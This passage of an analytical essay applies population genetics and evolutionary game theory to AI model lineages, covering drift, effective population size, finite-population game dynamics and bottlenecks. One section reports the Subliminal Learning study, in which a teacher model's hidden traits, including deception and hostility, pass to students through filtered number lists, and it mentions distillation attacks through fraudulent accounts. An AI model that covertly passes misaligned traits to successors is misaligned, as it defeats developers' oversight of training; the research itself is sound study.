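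Drift removes variety in every generation and real data restore some of it, until the two balance. If H* is the variety of the real data, the line of models settles at

$$H_{eq} = H^*\,\frac{m(2n+m-1)}{n+2nm+m^2} \approx H^*\,\frac{2m}{2m+1}$$

When real samples are a small minority of the training set, the missing share of variety is approximately 1/(2*m* + 1), which is Wright's FST, where *m* is the number of real samples per generation. One real sample per generation preserves two thirds of the source's variety and ten preserve 95%, whatever the size of the training set. Conservation biologists use the same reasoning when they recommend one migrant per generation for isolated animal populations.

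This rule applies to overall variety, and preserving rare knowledge takes far more data. If a fact occurs in one of every 10,000 real samples, a batch of 10,000 has only a 63% chance of including it, and the child model may fail to learn it even if it's there. Focusing the data on one subject helps. In a simulation with ten topics, using all the data on one topic preserved about half of that topic's rare items, while spreading the same amount over all ten preserved 7%.

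Gilestro's simulations of the exact model agreed with the formula to within 0.5%. The neural networks matched it less closely. Real data reduced the loss of variety in every network that Gilestro tested. The exact model kept 95% of its variety with about 5% real data, but the image generator, which is biased towards common outputs, needed about 10% to keep all thirty kinds of image. In a network that generates sequences, the benefit grew gradually over the whole range of real-data proportions, whereas the exact model gained most of the benefit from the first few percent.

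The network experiments varied the proportion of real data, so they support the comparison with immigration better than they support the claim that only the number of real samples matters. For that claim, Gilestro cites an earlier finding that the number of real samples predicts collapse better than their proportion. Similarly, about 250 documents were enough to teach a rare behaviour to models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the largest models trained on twenty times as much data as the smallest.

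The formula also describes a final balance that large training sets approach very slowly. With 200 inherited samples and ten real ones, variety nears its final value within a few dozen generations. With two million inherited samples instead of 200, this would take hundreds of thousands of generations. Even without real data, drift would remove only one two-millionth of the variety per generation. If a model with so much training data loses variety quickly, the cause is probably a bias in how it learns rather than drift.

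### Which traits pass through distillation

A developer that distils another's model usually wants a particular skill, but other traits may transfer too, depending partly on whether the two models share a base. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Subliminal Learning*. They told a "teacher" model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on the lists. After training, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before.

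Harmful tendencies passed on in the same way. One teacher had learned to write insecure code and had become hostile or deceptive in other situations. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists. Students trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, while students of ordinary teachers did so less than 1% of the time.

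The transfer generally failed when teacher and student had different base models. Preferences did transfer in both directions between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started training from the same initial weights. In an experiment with small image classifiers, students trained on a teacher's responses to random noise, using only outputs that had nothing to do with digits. A student that started from the teacher's initial weights learned to recognise handwritten digits correctly more than half the time, but a student with different initial weights did not learn the task.

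Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that helps explain this. If a teacher and student start from the same weights and the teacher has changed only slightly, a small step towards imitating the teacher on any input moves the student's weights in the teacher's direction, or at least not away from it. If they start from different weights, the same step may not have this effect.

Distillation within a lineage can therefore carry hidden traits along with the skill the developer wants, much as copying the weights does. Distillation between lineages seems more likely to leave hidden traits behind, which weakens hitchhiking. But traits that are visible in the training data can still spread between lineages. If a teacher's answers flatter the user, a student with a different base model can learn to flatter from them. The experiments used narrow tests, such as favourite animals, so they don't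 show how much hidden influence survives in a commercial model that trains on many other kinds of data.

### How common distillation is

Developers' models are sometimes distilled into one another, in some cases openly. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek described fine-tuning six models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model. The resulting models inherited their weights from one developer and much of their reasoning behaviour from another, so tracing the lineage of their weights would not show where that behaviour came from.

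Other cases are disputed or secret. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. This is one company's account of its competitors, and it does not report how the exchanges affected the models trained on them.

Gilestro reports that in documented cases models rather than people produced more than 98% of the data for alignment, the stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. That figure doesn't separate a developer's own models from those of its competitors, so it can't be used as a migration rate. To estimate one, researchers would need to know which models produced each developer's training data and which behaviours the new models kept. If most of the data came from one leading developer, that developer would be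 the source in Hössjer's sense and the others would be sinks. For the behaviours that spread this way, adding sinks would not raise the effective size.

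## When infinite-population game theory misleads

If most developers copy their models' behaviour from one source, the population in which a behaviour competes may be very small. Predictions about which behaviours will win often come from *evolutionary game theory*, which studies populations where an individual's success depends on what the others do. Its standard tool, the replicator equation, assumes an infinite population. Deriving the equation from a finite population shows what this assumption leaves out.

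### From random steps to the replicator equation

Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, started from the Moran process. With selection, an individual's chance of being copied is proportional to its type's rate of copying, $f_A$ or $f_B$, while removal stays entirely random. In a game, these rates depend on *x*, the share of type A. The number of A individuals rises by one if the copied individual is A and the removed one is B, and it falls by one in the opposite case:

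$$T^+ = x(1-x)\,\frac{f_A}{\bar f} \qquad\qquad T^- = x(1-x)\,\frac{f_B}{\bar f}$$

Each such step changes *x* by 1/N, and a generation has N steps. The average change over a generation is therefore the difference between the two probabilities, which is the directed term:

$$a(x) = T^+ - T^- = x(1-x)\,\frac{f_A-f_B}{\bar f}$$

The variance of a single step is about $(T^+ + T^-)/N^2$. Over N steps this adds up to the variance of the noise term:

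$$b^2(x) = \frac{T^+ + T^-}{N}$$

As N grows, the directed term stays the same and the variance of the noise shrinks as 1/N. Only the directed term remains in an infinite population. Since $(1-x)(f_A-f_B)$ equals $f_A-\bar f$, the result is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{x\,(f_A-\bar f)}{\bar f}$$

The *adjusted replicator equation* divides the ordinary replicator equation by the average rate of copying. Traulsen and colleagues simulated a game between cooperators and defectors a million times and found that the finite population's departure from the adjusted equation shrank as 1/N, where N is the population size.

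Suppose A has a 5% advantage and half of the population. Selection then adds about 1.2 percentage points to its share per generation. In a population of 1,000, the typical random change is 2.2 points, so chance outweighs selection in any single generation. But random changes partly cancel out over time, so after ten generations selection has added about 12 points, while the net random change is typically only 7.

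### Other copying rules have other limits

*Discrete stochastic processes, replicator and Fokker-Planck equations of coevolutionary dynamics* (Claussen, 2008) compares three rules for who copies whom. In the table, $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the payoffs of the two types, and *w* is the strength of selection.

| Copying rule | Infinite-population limit |
|---|---|
| Moran process: successful individuals leave more copies in the population as a whole | Adjusted replicator equation |
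| Linear comparison: one individual compares itself with another, and its chance of switching rises in proportion to the difference in payoff | Ordinary replicator equation, up to a constant speed |
| Fermi comparison: the same, but the chance of switching follows an S-shaped curve | $\dfrac{dx}{dt}=x(1-x)\tanh\!\left[\dfrac{w}{2}(\pi_A-\pi_B)\right]$ |

The Moran rule suits a data centre that allots new sessions according to each model's total use. The comparison rules suit customers who look at what one other customer has and may switch. The choice of rule matters a great deal when two populations interact, but hardly at all with two types in a single population, where the three infinite-population limits have the same equilibria and differ only in speed. All three rules also assume a fixed population size, which AI systems don't have.

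### A 5% advantage among 4 and among 1,000

Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, give the probability that a type takes over from any starting number *j*. It depends only on the ratio of a step down to a step up, $\gamma_i = T^-/T^+$, when there are *i* individuals of type A:

$$\phi_j = \frac{1+\sum_{k=1}^{j-1}\prod_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i}{1+\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\prod_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i}$$

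If A has a constant advantage *s*, every ratio is 1/(1 + *s*). For a type that starts with half of the population, the formula then simplifies to

$$\phi_{N/2} = \frac{1}{1+(1+s)^{-N/2}}$$

| Population size | Chance that a type with a 5% advantage takes over from one half |
|---|---|
| 4 | 52% |
| 10 | 56% |
| 100 | 92% |
| 1,000 | All but about one case in 40 billion |
| Infinite (replicator equation) | 100% |

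The replicator equation predicts that A takes over in every row, reaching 99% after about 95 generations. In a population of four, however, one type disappears after just over two generations on average. By then, A's advantage has raised its expected share by only about two percentage points, and selection can't raise it further because only one type remains.

The infinite-population model can mislead even when the population is large, if selection is too weak. If the advantage is 0.01% instead of 5%, A wins only 51% of the time in a population of 1,000. *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics* (Chalub and Souza, 2026) makes this condition precise by letting selection weaken as the population grows. If selection weakens more slowly than 1/N, the limit is the replicator equation. If it weakens in proportion to 1/N, drift and selection stay in balance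 however large the population, and the limit is a different equation that includes both.

### An argument against infinite-population predictions

These results suggest an argument against predicting the evolution of AI systems with equations that leave out population size:

1. Such an equation reliably predicts the winner only if N is large compared with 1/*s*.
2. For traits in a model's weights, the relevant individuals are stored models that people might deploy or modify, and there are few of them in effect.
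3. With so few individuals, chance decides which traits spread.

The conclusion is that the equation's predictions about these traits are unreliable.

The first premise is a mathematical fact, but the replicator equation can still be accurate in a small population if selection is strong. If two types start with five individuals each and one leaves twice as many copies as the other, the faster-copying type takes over the population 97% of the time. Similarly, if a new model is so much better that most customers switch to it, the replicator equation may predict the outcome well even though there are only ten models to choose from.

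Evidence for the second premise is mixed. Five leading closed models would be few by any standard. Fine-tuned models on Hugging Face have an estimated inbreeding size of about 150, which is small enough for some purposes only. With ordinary drift at that effective size, a type with a 5% advantage would win from an even start more than 99.9% of the time, and a type with a 0.5% advantage about 68% of the time. (Drift on Hugging Face is probably not ordinary, because a few parents have thousands of offspring.)

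The third premise also assumes that any outcome selection doesn't determine is random. A handful of executives may choose which models to keep for reasons that have little to do with the trait in question, and it is then reasonable to treat the trait's spread or loss as random. But if they all respond to the same law or scandal, the outcome may be quite predictable from facts that neither the replicator equation nor the Moran process includes.

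The argument applies most strongly to predictions that depend on small differences. In the example from Lo and Zhao's model, the half-aligned lineage grows about 1.7% faster per generation than the fully aligned one, so under the equation it must eventually take over. In a Moran population of five, an advantage of that size raises a single newcomer's chance of taking over from 20% to 20.7%. The equation identifies the favoured type correctly, but knowing which type is favoured barely helps predict the outcome.

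### Coexistence

In a *coexistence game*, each type does better when it is rare, and the replicator equation predicts a stable mixture that lasts forever. A finite population without new variants always loses one of the types eventually, but Traulsen and Hauert note that the average time this takes grows exponentially with both the population size N and the strength of selection.

Claussen analyses an extreme example with two types, in which individuals earn one point against the other type and none against their own, and these points alone determine who is copied. Selection pulls the population strongly towards an even mixture. From an even start, the average time until one type disappears is four generations in a population of four, 117 in a population of ten, and about 56,000 in a population of 20. An AI generation probably lasts at least three months, so 117 generations would take at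 least 29 years. The infinite-population prediction that both types persist is therefore good enough for practical purposes with only ten individuals.

Weak selection, by contrast, does little to maintain the equation's stable mixture in a small population. Suppose being rare raises a type's rate of copying by at most 10%. A population of ten then loses one of the types after about 6.9 generations, compared with 6.5 if neither type ever had an advantage.

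### Coordination

In a *coordination game*, each type does better when it is common. Suppose that agents use one of two message formats, A or B, and benefit only if their partner uses the same one. A's rate of copying rises by 30% if all partners use A, and B's rises by 20% if all partners use B. Under the replicator equation, A takes over if its share starts above 40% and disappears if it starts below. A single newcomer using A in a large population of B users would therefore always disappear, even though A is the better format.

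| Population size | Chance that a single A takes over | Chance that A takes over from one half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.6% | 54% |
| 100 | 0.07% | 74% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 98% |
| Infinite | Zero | 100% |

In a population of ten, a single A among nine B's has nearly the 10% chance of taking over that it would have if the formats made no difference. Small populations can therefore escape a poor convention that would trap a large population, but they can also lose a good one. If new variants keep appearing, the share of time spent on each format depends on how often each switch happens. A single B among nine A's has a 6.1% chance of taking over, so the population would spend somewhat more of its time using A. In a population of 100, a takeover by A is about 70 times as likely as one by B, although both are rare.

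These calculations assume that each agent is equally likely to meet any other agent and never plays against itself. These assumptions are less obviously valid for identical copies of a model.

### Cycles

Some games have no winning type. Suppose attackers choose between two methods and defenders guard against one of them. When most defenders guard against the first method, attackers switch to the second, the defenders follow, and the attackers switch back. Biologists use a game with these payoffs to describe courtship, and Traulsen and colleagues studied it with two populations of N individuals each.

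The ordinary replicator equation predicts that both populations go round in closed loops forever. Simulations with the corresponding comparison rule showed that in any finite population, the loops widen on average until one type disappears. The adjusted replicator equation predicts that the loops shrink towards an even mixture. In the corresponding Moran process, they shrink only if the population exceeds a critical size, which is smaller when selection is stronger. Below that size, they widen. A finite population can therefore move in the opposite direction from an infinite one, and predicting whether it will requires knowing how individuals copy each other.

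### Rare new variants

New variants can prevent permanent loss, but their effect also depends on population size. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2006), in *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations*, added mutation to the Moran process. For a population of size N with two types and no selection, they found a critical mutation rate of 1/(N + 2), below which the population usually consists almost entirely of one type and above which the two types usually coexist.

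The next game was between cooperators and defectors, and defectors always did better. With the same mutation rate and strength of selection, the most likely state in a population of 50 was no cooperators at all. In a population of 10,000, it was about 14% cooperators, as the infinite-population equation with mutation predicts. The mutation rate was below the critical value for the small population and above it for the large one. Likewise, a survey of a few AI models might find none with a rare disposition, even if mutation would keep that disposition at a steady level among thousands of models.

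### When the two models agree in the long run

The Moran process converges to the replicator equation as the population grows, but Chalub and Souza show that this does not guarantee the same long-run outcome in both models. Textbook summaries often describe the relation between the models as simple convergence. For example, *Discrete Event Population Updates* (Knight, Palmer-Liyu and Hutton, 2026) calls their central concepts consistent because of this convergence.

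They first compared where the replicator equation ends up from each starting point with the probability that A eventually takes over in a very large Moran population. In two-player games, the models are compatible if one type always does better or if the game is a coordination game. In coexistence games, they are compatible only if the stable mixture is exactly half and half. Otherwise, the type with the larger share of that mixture is practically certain to take over eventually if the population is large enough, whatever its initial share.

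For example, suppose type A has a 6% advantage over type B when A is very rare, no advantage at a share of 60%, and a 4% disadvantage when B is very rare. Under the replicator equation, A's share settles at 60%. In a Moran population of 100 that starts at that share, A takes over about 70% of the time, and one type or the other takes over after about 100 generations on average. In a population of 1,000, B takes over in about one in 14,000 runs, but it takes about 80,000 generations on average for either type to take over.

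The result is therefore about final outcomes that large populations may never reach in practice. Chalub and Souza say they do not study how the processes unfold over time. For AI systems, the larger population would follow the replicator equation for any period of practical interest, despite the formal incompatibility. If a generation lasts three months to a year, the smaller one might leave the mixture within 25 to 100 years.

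Chalub and Souza also started from a given mixture and looked for finite-population games that keep it stable in their sense. If the mixture is not half and half, individuals must interact in groups of at least three. If one type's stable share is below a third, the groups must have at least four members, and the required size grows without limit as that share approaches zero. A two-player game that keeps a mixture stable in the infinite model may therefore have no two-player counterpart in a finite population.

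### Conventions among copies of one model

The argument's second premise, that the relevant population is small, fails for some traits that agents hold in memory. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) tested how conventions form in populations built entirely from one language model. By the weights criterion, the effective number of lineages in each population was one, however many agents it contained.

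The agents played the *naming game*. At each step, two agents drawn at random each chose one of two words, such as "her" or "his". Both gained 100 points if they chose the same word and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent started with an empty memory and remembered only its last five interactions. The instructions didn't reward agreement across the whole population, but agents that adjust to their partners may still produce it.

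Running thousands of language models at once would have been too expensive, so Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each model was to choose each word for each of the 1,365 possible memories. Simulated agents then drew their words from these probabilities. Smaller experiments with the actual models gave closely matching results. The four models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, each played with eleven pairs of words.

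In small populations, a few early choices could settle the outcome, so different runs often ended with different words. As the population grew, a larger share of runs ended with the same word. For GPT-4o with the words "White" and "African", the share ending with "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100% across four increasing population sizes. Above a threshold size, every run that reached agreement ended with the same word.

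The threshold varied widely. Populations of only two Llama agents always chose the same word from "short" and "tall", whereas chance still affected whether QwQ populations of around 10,000 chose "Black" or "White". The winning word was not always the one a single agent preferred. Llama agents with empty memories leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

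Flint and colleagues also derived the infinite-population equation for this game. Let $y_k$ be the share of agents with memory *k*, and let $Q_{ij\to k}$ be the chance that an agent with memory *i* ends up with memory *k* after meeting one with memory *j*. The share then grows by the agents who arrive at that memory and shrinks by those who already had it:

$$\frac{dy_k}{dt} = \sum_{i,j} Q_{ij\to k}\,y_i\,y_j - y_k$$

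Simulations of large populations converged to the equation's predictions. For most combinations of model and words, either only agreement on the winning word was stable, or agreement on either word was stable and the starting point favoured the winner. The equation also accounted for the exceptions, including large Llama populations that never agreed on "old" or "young".

The agents' probabilities were the same at every population size, so size could affect the outcome only through chance. The relevant N was the number of agents, even though they all shared the same weights. For conventions of this kind, infinite-population theory can work well even when all the agents come from a single lineage.

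However, the objection applies only to traits in memory. Large populations of QwQ and Phi-4 agreed on "her", while those of GPT-4o and Llama agreed on "his". The number of agents makes each model's outcome predictable, but which outcome becomes widespread depends on which model people deploy. People may choose among only a few models, so drift could decide that choice even if a million agents then settled on the same word every time.

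### Large populations that are not well mixed

The equation also assumes that any two agents can meet. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the same recorded probabilities in networks of up to 100,000 agents. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word usually won in every type of network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o.

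| Number of agents | Runs won by "she" when any two agents can meet | Runs won by "he" when each agent has four fixed partners |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% |

The reversal became stronger as the population grew, whereas an effect of finite-population noise would have faded. A large population made the outcome predictable in both arrangements, but the well-mixed equation predicted the wrong word in one of them.

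Randomness in the agents' own answers can slow or speed agreement, depending on the model. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the game in which language models decided whether to accept a partner's word, in populations of 50 to 150. Raising the temperature slowed agreement among copies of Llama 3.1 8B, which became more likely to drop their own words for unfamiliar ones, but sped it among copies of Phi-3 14B. At the lowest temperature, 150 Phi-3 copies collected more than thirty words each and had not agreed after 175,000 interactions, while at the highest they held about one word each within roughly 10,000.

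Temperature changes how agents respond on average, so it affects the directed term as well as the noise. Adding agents averages out the noise but not the change in the average response.

### Group limits that may come from reading

In another experiment, larger groups became less able to agree. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave each agent a list of every other agent's choice between two equally good options and asked it to choose again. If *m* is the share of agents who prefer the first option minus the share who prefer the second, the probability of choosing the first was close to

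$$P(m) = \tfrac12\bigl[1+\tanh(\beta m)\bigr]$$

β measures how strongly agents follow the majority. For most models, it eventually fell as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that full agreement became practically unattainable above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, argues that these limits come from the models' perception and not from finite-population noise. In a very large group, *m* settles where *m* = tanh(β*m*), and a lasting majority exists whenever β is above 1, whatever the group's size. A limit on size can therefore arise only if β falls below 1 as the group grows. Itkin attributes this fall to models getting worse at noticing a narrow majority in a long list. When Itkin added the exact totals to GPT-4o's prompt, β stopped falling and the limit disappeared. Two newer models, Claude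 Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, showed no limit even without the totals.

The disagreement is partly about how to define consensus. De Marzo and colleagues required unanimity, which needs β to exceed about half the natural logarithm of N. If β is 1.5 regardless of group size, chance soon makes a group of ten unanimous, whereas a group of 1,000 hovers around 93% agreement. By this standard, noise does matter, because it helps the small group reach unanimity.

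It is also unclear whether the models misread the list. De Marzo and colleagues found no major loss of accuracy on simple counting tasks as lists got longer. Itkin found that GPT-4o's answers did not get worse as group size increased when it was asked only which option was more common. Itkin treats this as support for the perception account, but it could also mean that the model can read a long list but doesn't read it carefully when asked for its own choice.

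On either reading, β drops because each agent responds differently to a larger group. Effective population size describes how much chance affects which agents are copied, so it can't be inferred from a limit that disappears when someone adds two totals to a prompt.

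## Populations whose size changes or responds to success

The Moran process replaces every individual that disappears, so its population never grows or shrinks. But the number of AI systems changes constantly. Some changes, such as those caused by a chip shortage, do not depend on which types are present. Others happen because one type attracts more customers than another.

### Why one small generation dominates

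When the size changes for outside reasons, a generation with N individuals loses about 1/N of its variety to drift. These losses roughly add up over *t* generations, so a constant population with the same total loss would have the size

$$N_e \approx \frac{t}{1/N_1 + 1/N_2 + \dots + 1/N_t}$$

When a population's size changes between generations, its effective size (Ne) is the harmonic mean of the sizes. Deffner and colleagues give the example of a population that has 1,000 members for nine generations and 10 for one. Its average size is 901, but its effective size is about 92, because the small generation, or *bottleneck*, causes more than nine tenths of the drift. If the other nine generations had a million members each, Ne would rise only to 100, whereas doubling the small generation to 20 would raise it to 169.

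Deffner and colleagues also use this effective size to predict how many variants of a cultural trait the population has. If each learner has a 10% chance of inventing a new variant, the predicted number is 41, compared with 223 in a population that has always had 500 members. But once the population is back at 1,000, about 100 learners invent a new variant in every generation, so 41 must be too low. The harmonic mean measures how much drift has occurred, not how quickly new variants replace the lost ones. Deffner and colleagues acknowledge that culture may recover from a bottleneck much faster than genes do.

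Biologists who study evolution in the laboratory create bottlenecks every day. In *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli*, Sprouffske, Aguilar-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018) grew bacteria for about 3,000 generations, moving one part in 100,000 of each culture to fresh medium daily. The transferred cells had to double about 17 times to restore the population. If 5,000 cells are transferred, they grow to 500 million, but the harmonic mean over the 17 generations is only about 42,500. If every cell divides exactly once per generation, growth adds no drift, and Ne is twice this harmonic mean. Sprouffske and colleagues report effective sizes between 42,500 and 92,800 for their strains, before allowing for linked selection.

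The daily drift hardly depends on how large the culture becomes. Ten more doublings would produce a thousand times as many cells, but nearly all the drift would still come from the dilution and the first few generations after it.

### When retiring a model is a bottleneck

Traits in a model's weights go through a bottleneck only when few stored models supply the next generation. If a developer shut down all but ten of its ten million sessions overnight, no such trait would disappear, because the sessions it started in the morning would load the same weights as before.

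| Event | Effect on traits in the weights |
|---|---|
| A developer restarts most of its sessions | None |
| A developer replaces a model with a fine-tuned version of it | Only the traits that fine-tuning altered change, and the lineage keeps its share |
| A developer replaces its own model with a derivative of a competitor's | The old model's lineage loses its share and may disappear |
| People build all new models from five of the 100 in use | A bottleneck of five |

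In the last case, if people choose the five models at random, a habit found in ten of the 100 has a 58% chance of vanishing. Running a thousand times as many copies afterward doesn't change that chance. If people choose the five because of the habit, selection rather than drift causes its spread or loss.

The same events can have the opposite effects on traits stored in memory. Deleting the saved notes of 10,000 agents is a severe bottleneck for habits in those notes, even if the agents keep running the same model.

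### Capacity that switches at random

Mobilia (2026), in *Dynamics of fluctuating populations in multi-state switching environments*, studied two strains of microbes that compete while their *carrying capacity*, the number of individuals the environment can sustain, switches at random. Earlier models usually had only two states, feast and famine. Mobilia added intermediate states, so that conditions improve or worsen gradually.

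If the capacity switches slowly, one strain has usually won before conditions change, so the weaker strain's chance of taking over is the average of its chances at each fixed size. If the capacity switches many times during the competition, the effect is the same as that of a constant capacity equal to the harmonic mean, which is 90 for capacities of 50 and 450.

The table shows the results of Mobilia's formulas for a strain that reproduces at 98% of its rival's rate and starts as half the population. The environment spends equal time in each state.

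| Possible capacities | Chance that the slower strain takes over, slow switching | Fast switching |
|---|---|---|
| Always 250 | 7% | 7% |
| 50, 450 | 19% | 29% |
| 50, 250, 450 | 15% | 24% |
| 50, 150, 250, 350, 450 | 13% | 20% |
| 50, 70, 450 | 24% | 30% |

The average capacity is 250 in each of the first four rows, but the slower strain does much better when the capacity varies, because chance has more influence when capacity is low. Intermediate states reduce this benefit if they are fairly mild and increase it if they are harsh. Mobilia's simulations agreed well with the formulas for both slow and fast switching.

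Fluctuations can also change which type has the advantage. In *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments* (2026), large populations evolved towards the fastest long-run growth, while small ones evolved towards safer strategies that grow more slowly. A small population is more likely to die out in a bad period, which would erase any gains from faster growth in good periods.

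### Cooperation in growing groups

In other models, the population's size depends on which types it contains. Melbinger, Cremer and Frey (2010), in *Evolutionary game theory in growing populations*, considered cooperators that produce something that benefits their whole group, as some bacteria release molecules that collect iron. Producing it slows a cooperator's reproduction, so cheaters, which benefit without producing it, always reproduce faster than cooperators in the same group. But groups with more cooperators grow faster and become larger.

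Let *x* be the share of cooperators, *s* the strength of selection and *p* the extent to which cooperators speed up the group's growth. Without chance, the share changes according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -s(1+px)\,x(1-x)$$

This is never positive, so cooperators cannot increase their share. Yet when Melbinger and colleagues simulated 10,000 small groups, each starting with equal numbers of both types, the overall share of cooperators rose for a while.

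Suppose that chance leaves one group of four with three cooperators and another with one. The average share is still 50%. The first group then grows to 300 members and the second to 100, while the cheaters' advantage lowers the cooperators' share from 75% to 70% in the first group and from 25% to 20% in the second. There are now 230 cooperators among 400 individuals, or 57.5%. Their share has fallen in both groups but risen overall, because the more cooperative group grew more.

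This requires small founding groups and weak selection. If each group starts with N₀ members and a share *x*₀ of cooperators, the approximate condition is

$$sN_0 < \frac{p}{1+px_0}$$

The simulations used *p* = 10, a value based on experiments with microbes, and *s* = 0.05. With these values and equal starting numbers, founding groups must have fewer than about 33 members. *Evolutionary and Population Dynamics* (2011) found that the increase lasts longer when founding groups are smaller. Cheaters still win in the end unless something interrupts them. Melbinger and colleagues suggest that cooperation might persist if groups regularly break up and new ones form from a few members.

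If many companies each start with a few AI agents and expand the teams that do well, agents that share useful notes could become more common overall while becoming less common within every team. The teams would have to start with different mixtures of agents. If all the agents used the same model and instructions and had no saved memories, there would be no heritable differences for growth to amplify.

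### Games that determine the size of the population

Huang, Hauert and Traulsen (2015), in *Stochastic game dynamics under demographic fluctuations*, model a population whose size depends on the payoffs of the game, unlike a Moran population, whose size is fixed. Both types reproduce at the same rate, but individuals sometimes die when they compete, and a higher payoff makes this less likely. A population of one type therefore fluctuates around a size proportional to the payoff its members get from each other. In their main example, this size is 1,000 individuals for a payoff of 1 and 250 for a payoff of 0.25.

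The shares can change as well. In one coexistence game, the replicator equation predicts equal shares, but this model's equations predict 77% for one type. Czuppon and Traulsen (2018) found in *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* that a newcomer's success in the same model depends most on how often it dies in competition with the residents, because at first it has almost nobody else to compete with.

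The whole population can also die out, which is impossible in a Moran process. Extinction is certain eventually, but the expected time until it happens grows rapidly with population size. Cooperators sustain a larger population than defectors, so they are less likely to die out in any given period. The risk also depends on the birth and death rates. If the birth rate is 0.6 and the death rate is 0.1, as in Huang and colleagues' example, a group of ten founders almost never dies out before it has grown. If the death rate were 0.5, it would die out about 16% of the time. For AI, the equivalent would be customers abandoning a kind of service altogether, instead of switching from one model to another.

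### When noise reverses selection

Random fluctuations can favour the type that reproduces more slowly. Constable, Rogers and colleagues (2016), in *Demographic noise can reverse the direction of deterministic selection*, compared producers of a shared resource with non-producers. Let $N_x$ be the average population size that producers sustain on their own and $N_y$ the smaller size that non-producers sustain.

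If production does not slow reproduction, a single producer takes over a population of $N_y$ non-producers with probability 1/$N_y$, and a single non-producer takes over a population of $N_x$ producers with probability 1/$N_x$. With $N_x$ = 200 and $N_y$ = 100, these probabilities are 1% and 0.5%. Neither type reproduces faster, but producers are harder to displace because their population is larger.

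Now suppose that production lowers a producer's birth rate by a fraction ε. Expressed in terms of population sizes, the condition for producers to keep their advantage is

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\ln(N_x/N_y)}{N_y}$$

In a large population, only a tiny disadvantage satisfies this condition. But if the population consists of many small patches with little migration between them, the condition depends on patch size instead, and the tolerable disadvantage doubles.

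| Non-producers alone | Producers alone | Highest cost at which producers have the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 0.69% |
| 1 million | 2 million | 0.00007% |
| 10,000 patches of 100 | 10,000 patches of 200 | 1.4% |

The second and third rows have the same total population, but the tolerable cost differs by a factor of 20,000. Patches help less if individuals or the shared resource move too easily between them. Constable and colleagues conclude that the effect is unrealistic in well-mixed yeast, whose populations are too large, but plausible in yeast that grows in patches. In an experiment they cite, non-producing yeast that started at 1% of the population on a plate became undetectable after about 800 generations. This fits their theory, although producers may also have done better because they were closest to the sugar they released.

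Very uneven reproduction can also reverse the direction of selection. Wang, Su and colleagues (2022), in *The arrow of evolution when the offspring variance is large*, studied defectors who have more offspring than cooperators on average, but also more variable numbers of them. If a higher payoff adds δ₂ times as much to the variance as to the average, selection favours cooperators when δ₂ exceeds the carrying capacity. This can't happen when offspring arrive one at a time, because δ₂ is then 1. They have to arrive in batches that are typically about as large as the whole population. Such batches would be very unusual for most animals, but a single decision can fill a data centre with copies of one AI model.

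McLeod and Day (2019), in *Social evolution under demographic stochasticity*, showed that random fluctuations always favour altruism that changes the recipient's death rate. They can favour or disfavour altruism that changes the recipient's birth rate, depending on how quickly the population turns over relative to its size. For AI agents, it could therefore matter whether cooperation keeps existing agents in service or leads people to start new ones.

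Reversals are most likely when the types are almost equally successful. *Stochastic reversal of deterministic selection in epidemic strain competition* (2026) reports them between competing strains of a disease, and finds that selection increasingly determines the outcome as the difference between the strains grows. For AI systems, the result again depends on the size of the relevant population. If 20 stored models are in use without cooperation and 40 with it, Constable and colleagues' formula allows cooperators a disadvantage of about 3.5%, although it is less accurate for such small numbers. If the relevant individuals are millions of instances, the disadvantage it allows is negligible.

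### Computing power as a ceiling

In these models, a population takes time to grow, but a developer can start an AI instance within seconds. The number of instances therefore follows demand until the available computing power runs out. Computing power is the carrying capacity, and an AI population can reach it almost immediately.

A fixed supply of hardware limits how far models of cooperation apply. If two types of agent compete for a fixed number of servers that are always full, the total number of agents is the same whichever type wins, and neither type gains the protection of larger numbers. The effect could return if one type earned enough money for its developer to buy more hardware. It would then depend on investment and construction, which take months or years and are influenced by many other factors.

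Adding hardware also doesn't create lineages. In the earlier example of four lineages, the effective number stays at 2.7 if each lineage runs a thousand times as many copies, because the shares don't change. If only the largest lineage grows a thousandfold, the effective number falls almost to 1. It can't exceed 4 however the new copies are distributed, because a fifth lineage requires someone to train another base model.

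The extra copies may not change the other two numbers much either. Correlation between instances still limits the number of independent draws, and Ne for traits in the weights still depends on how many separate decisions determine which models people use and build on.

### A population threshold for growth

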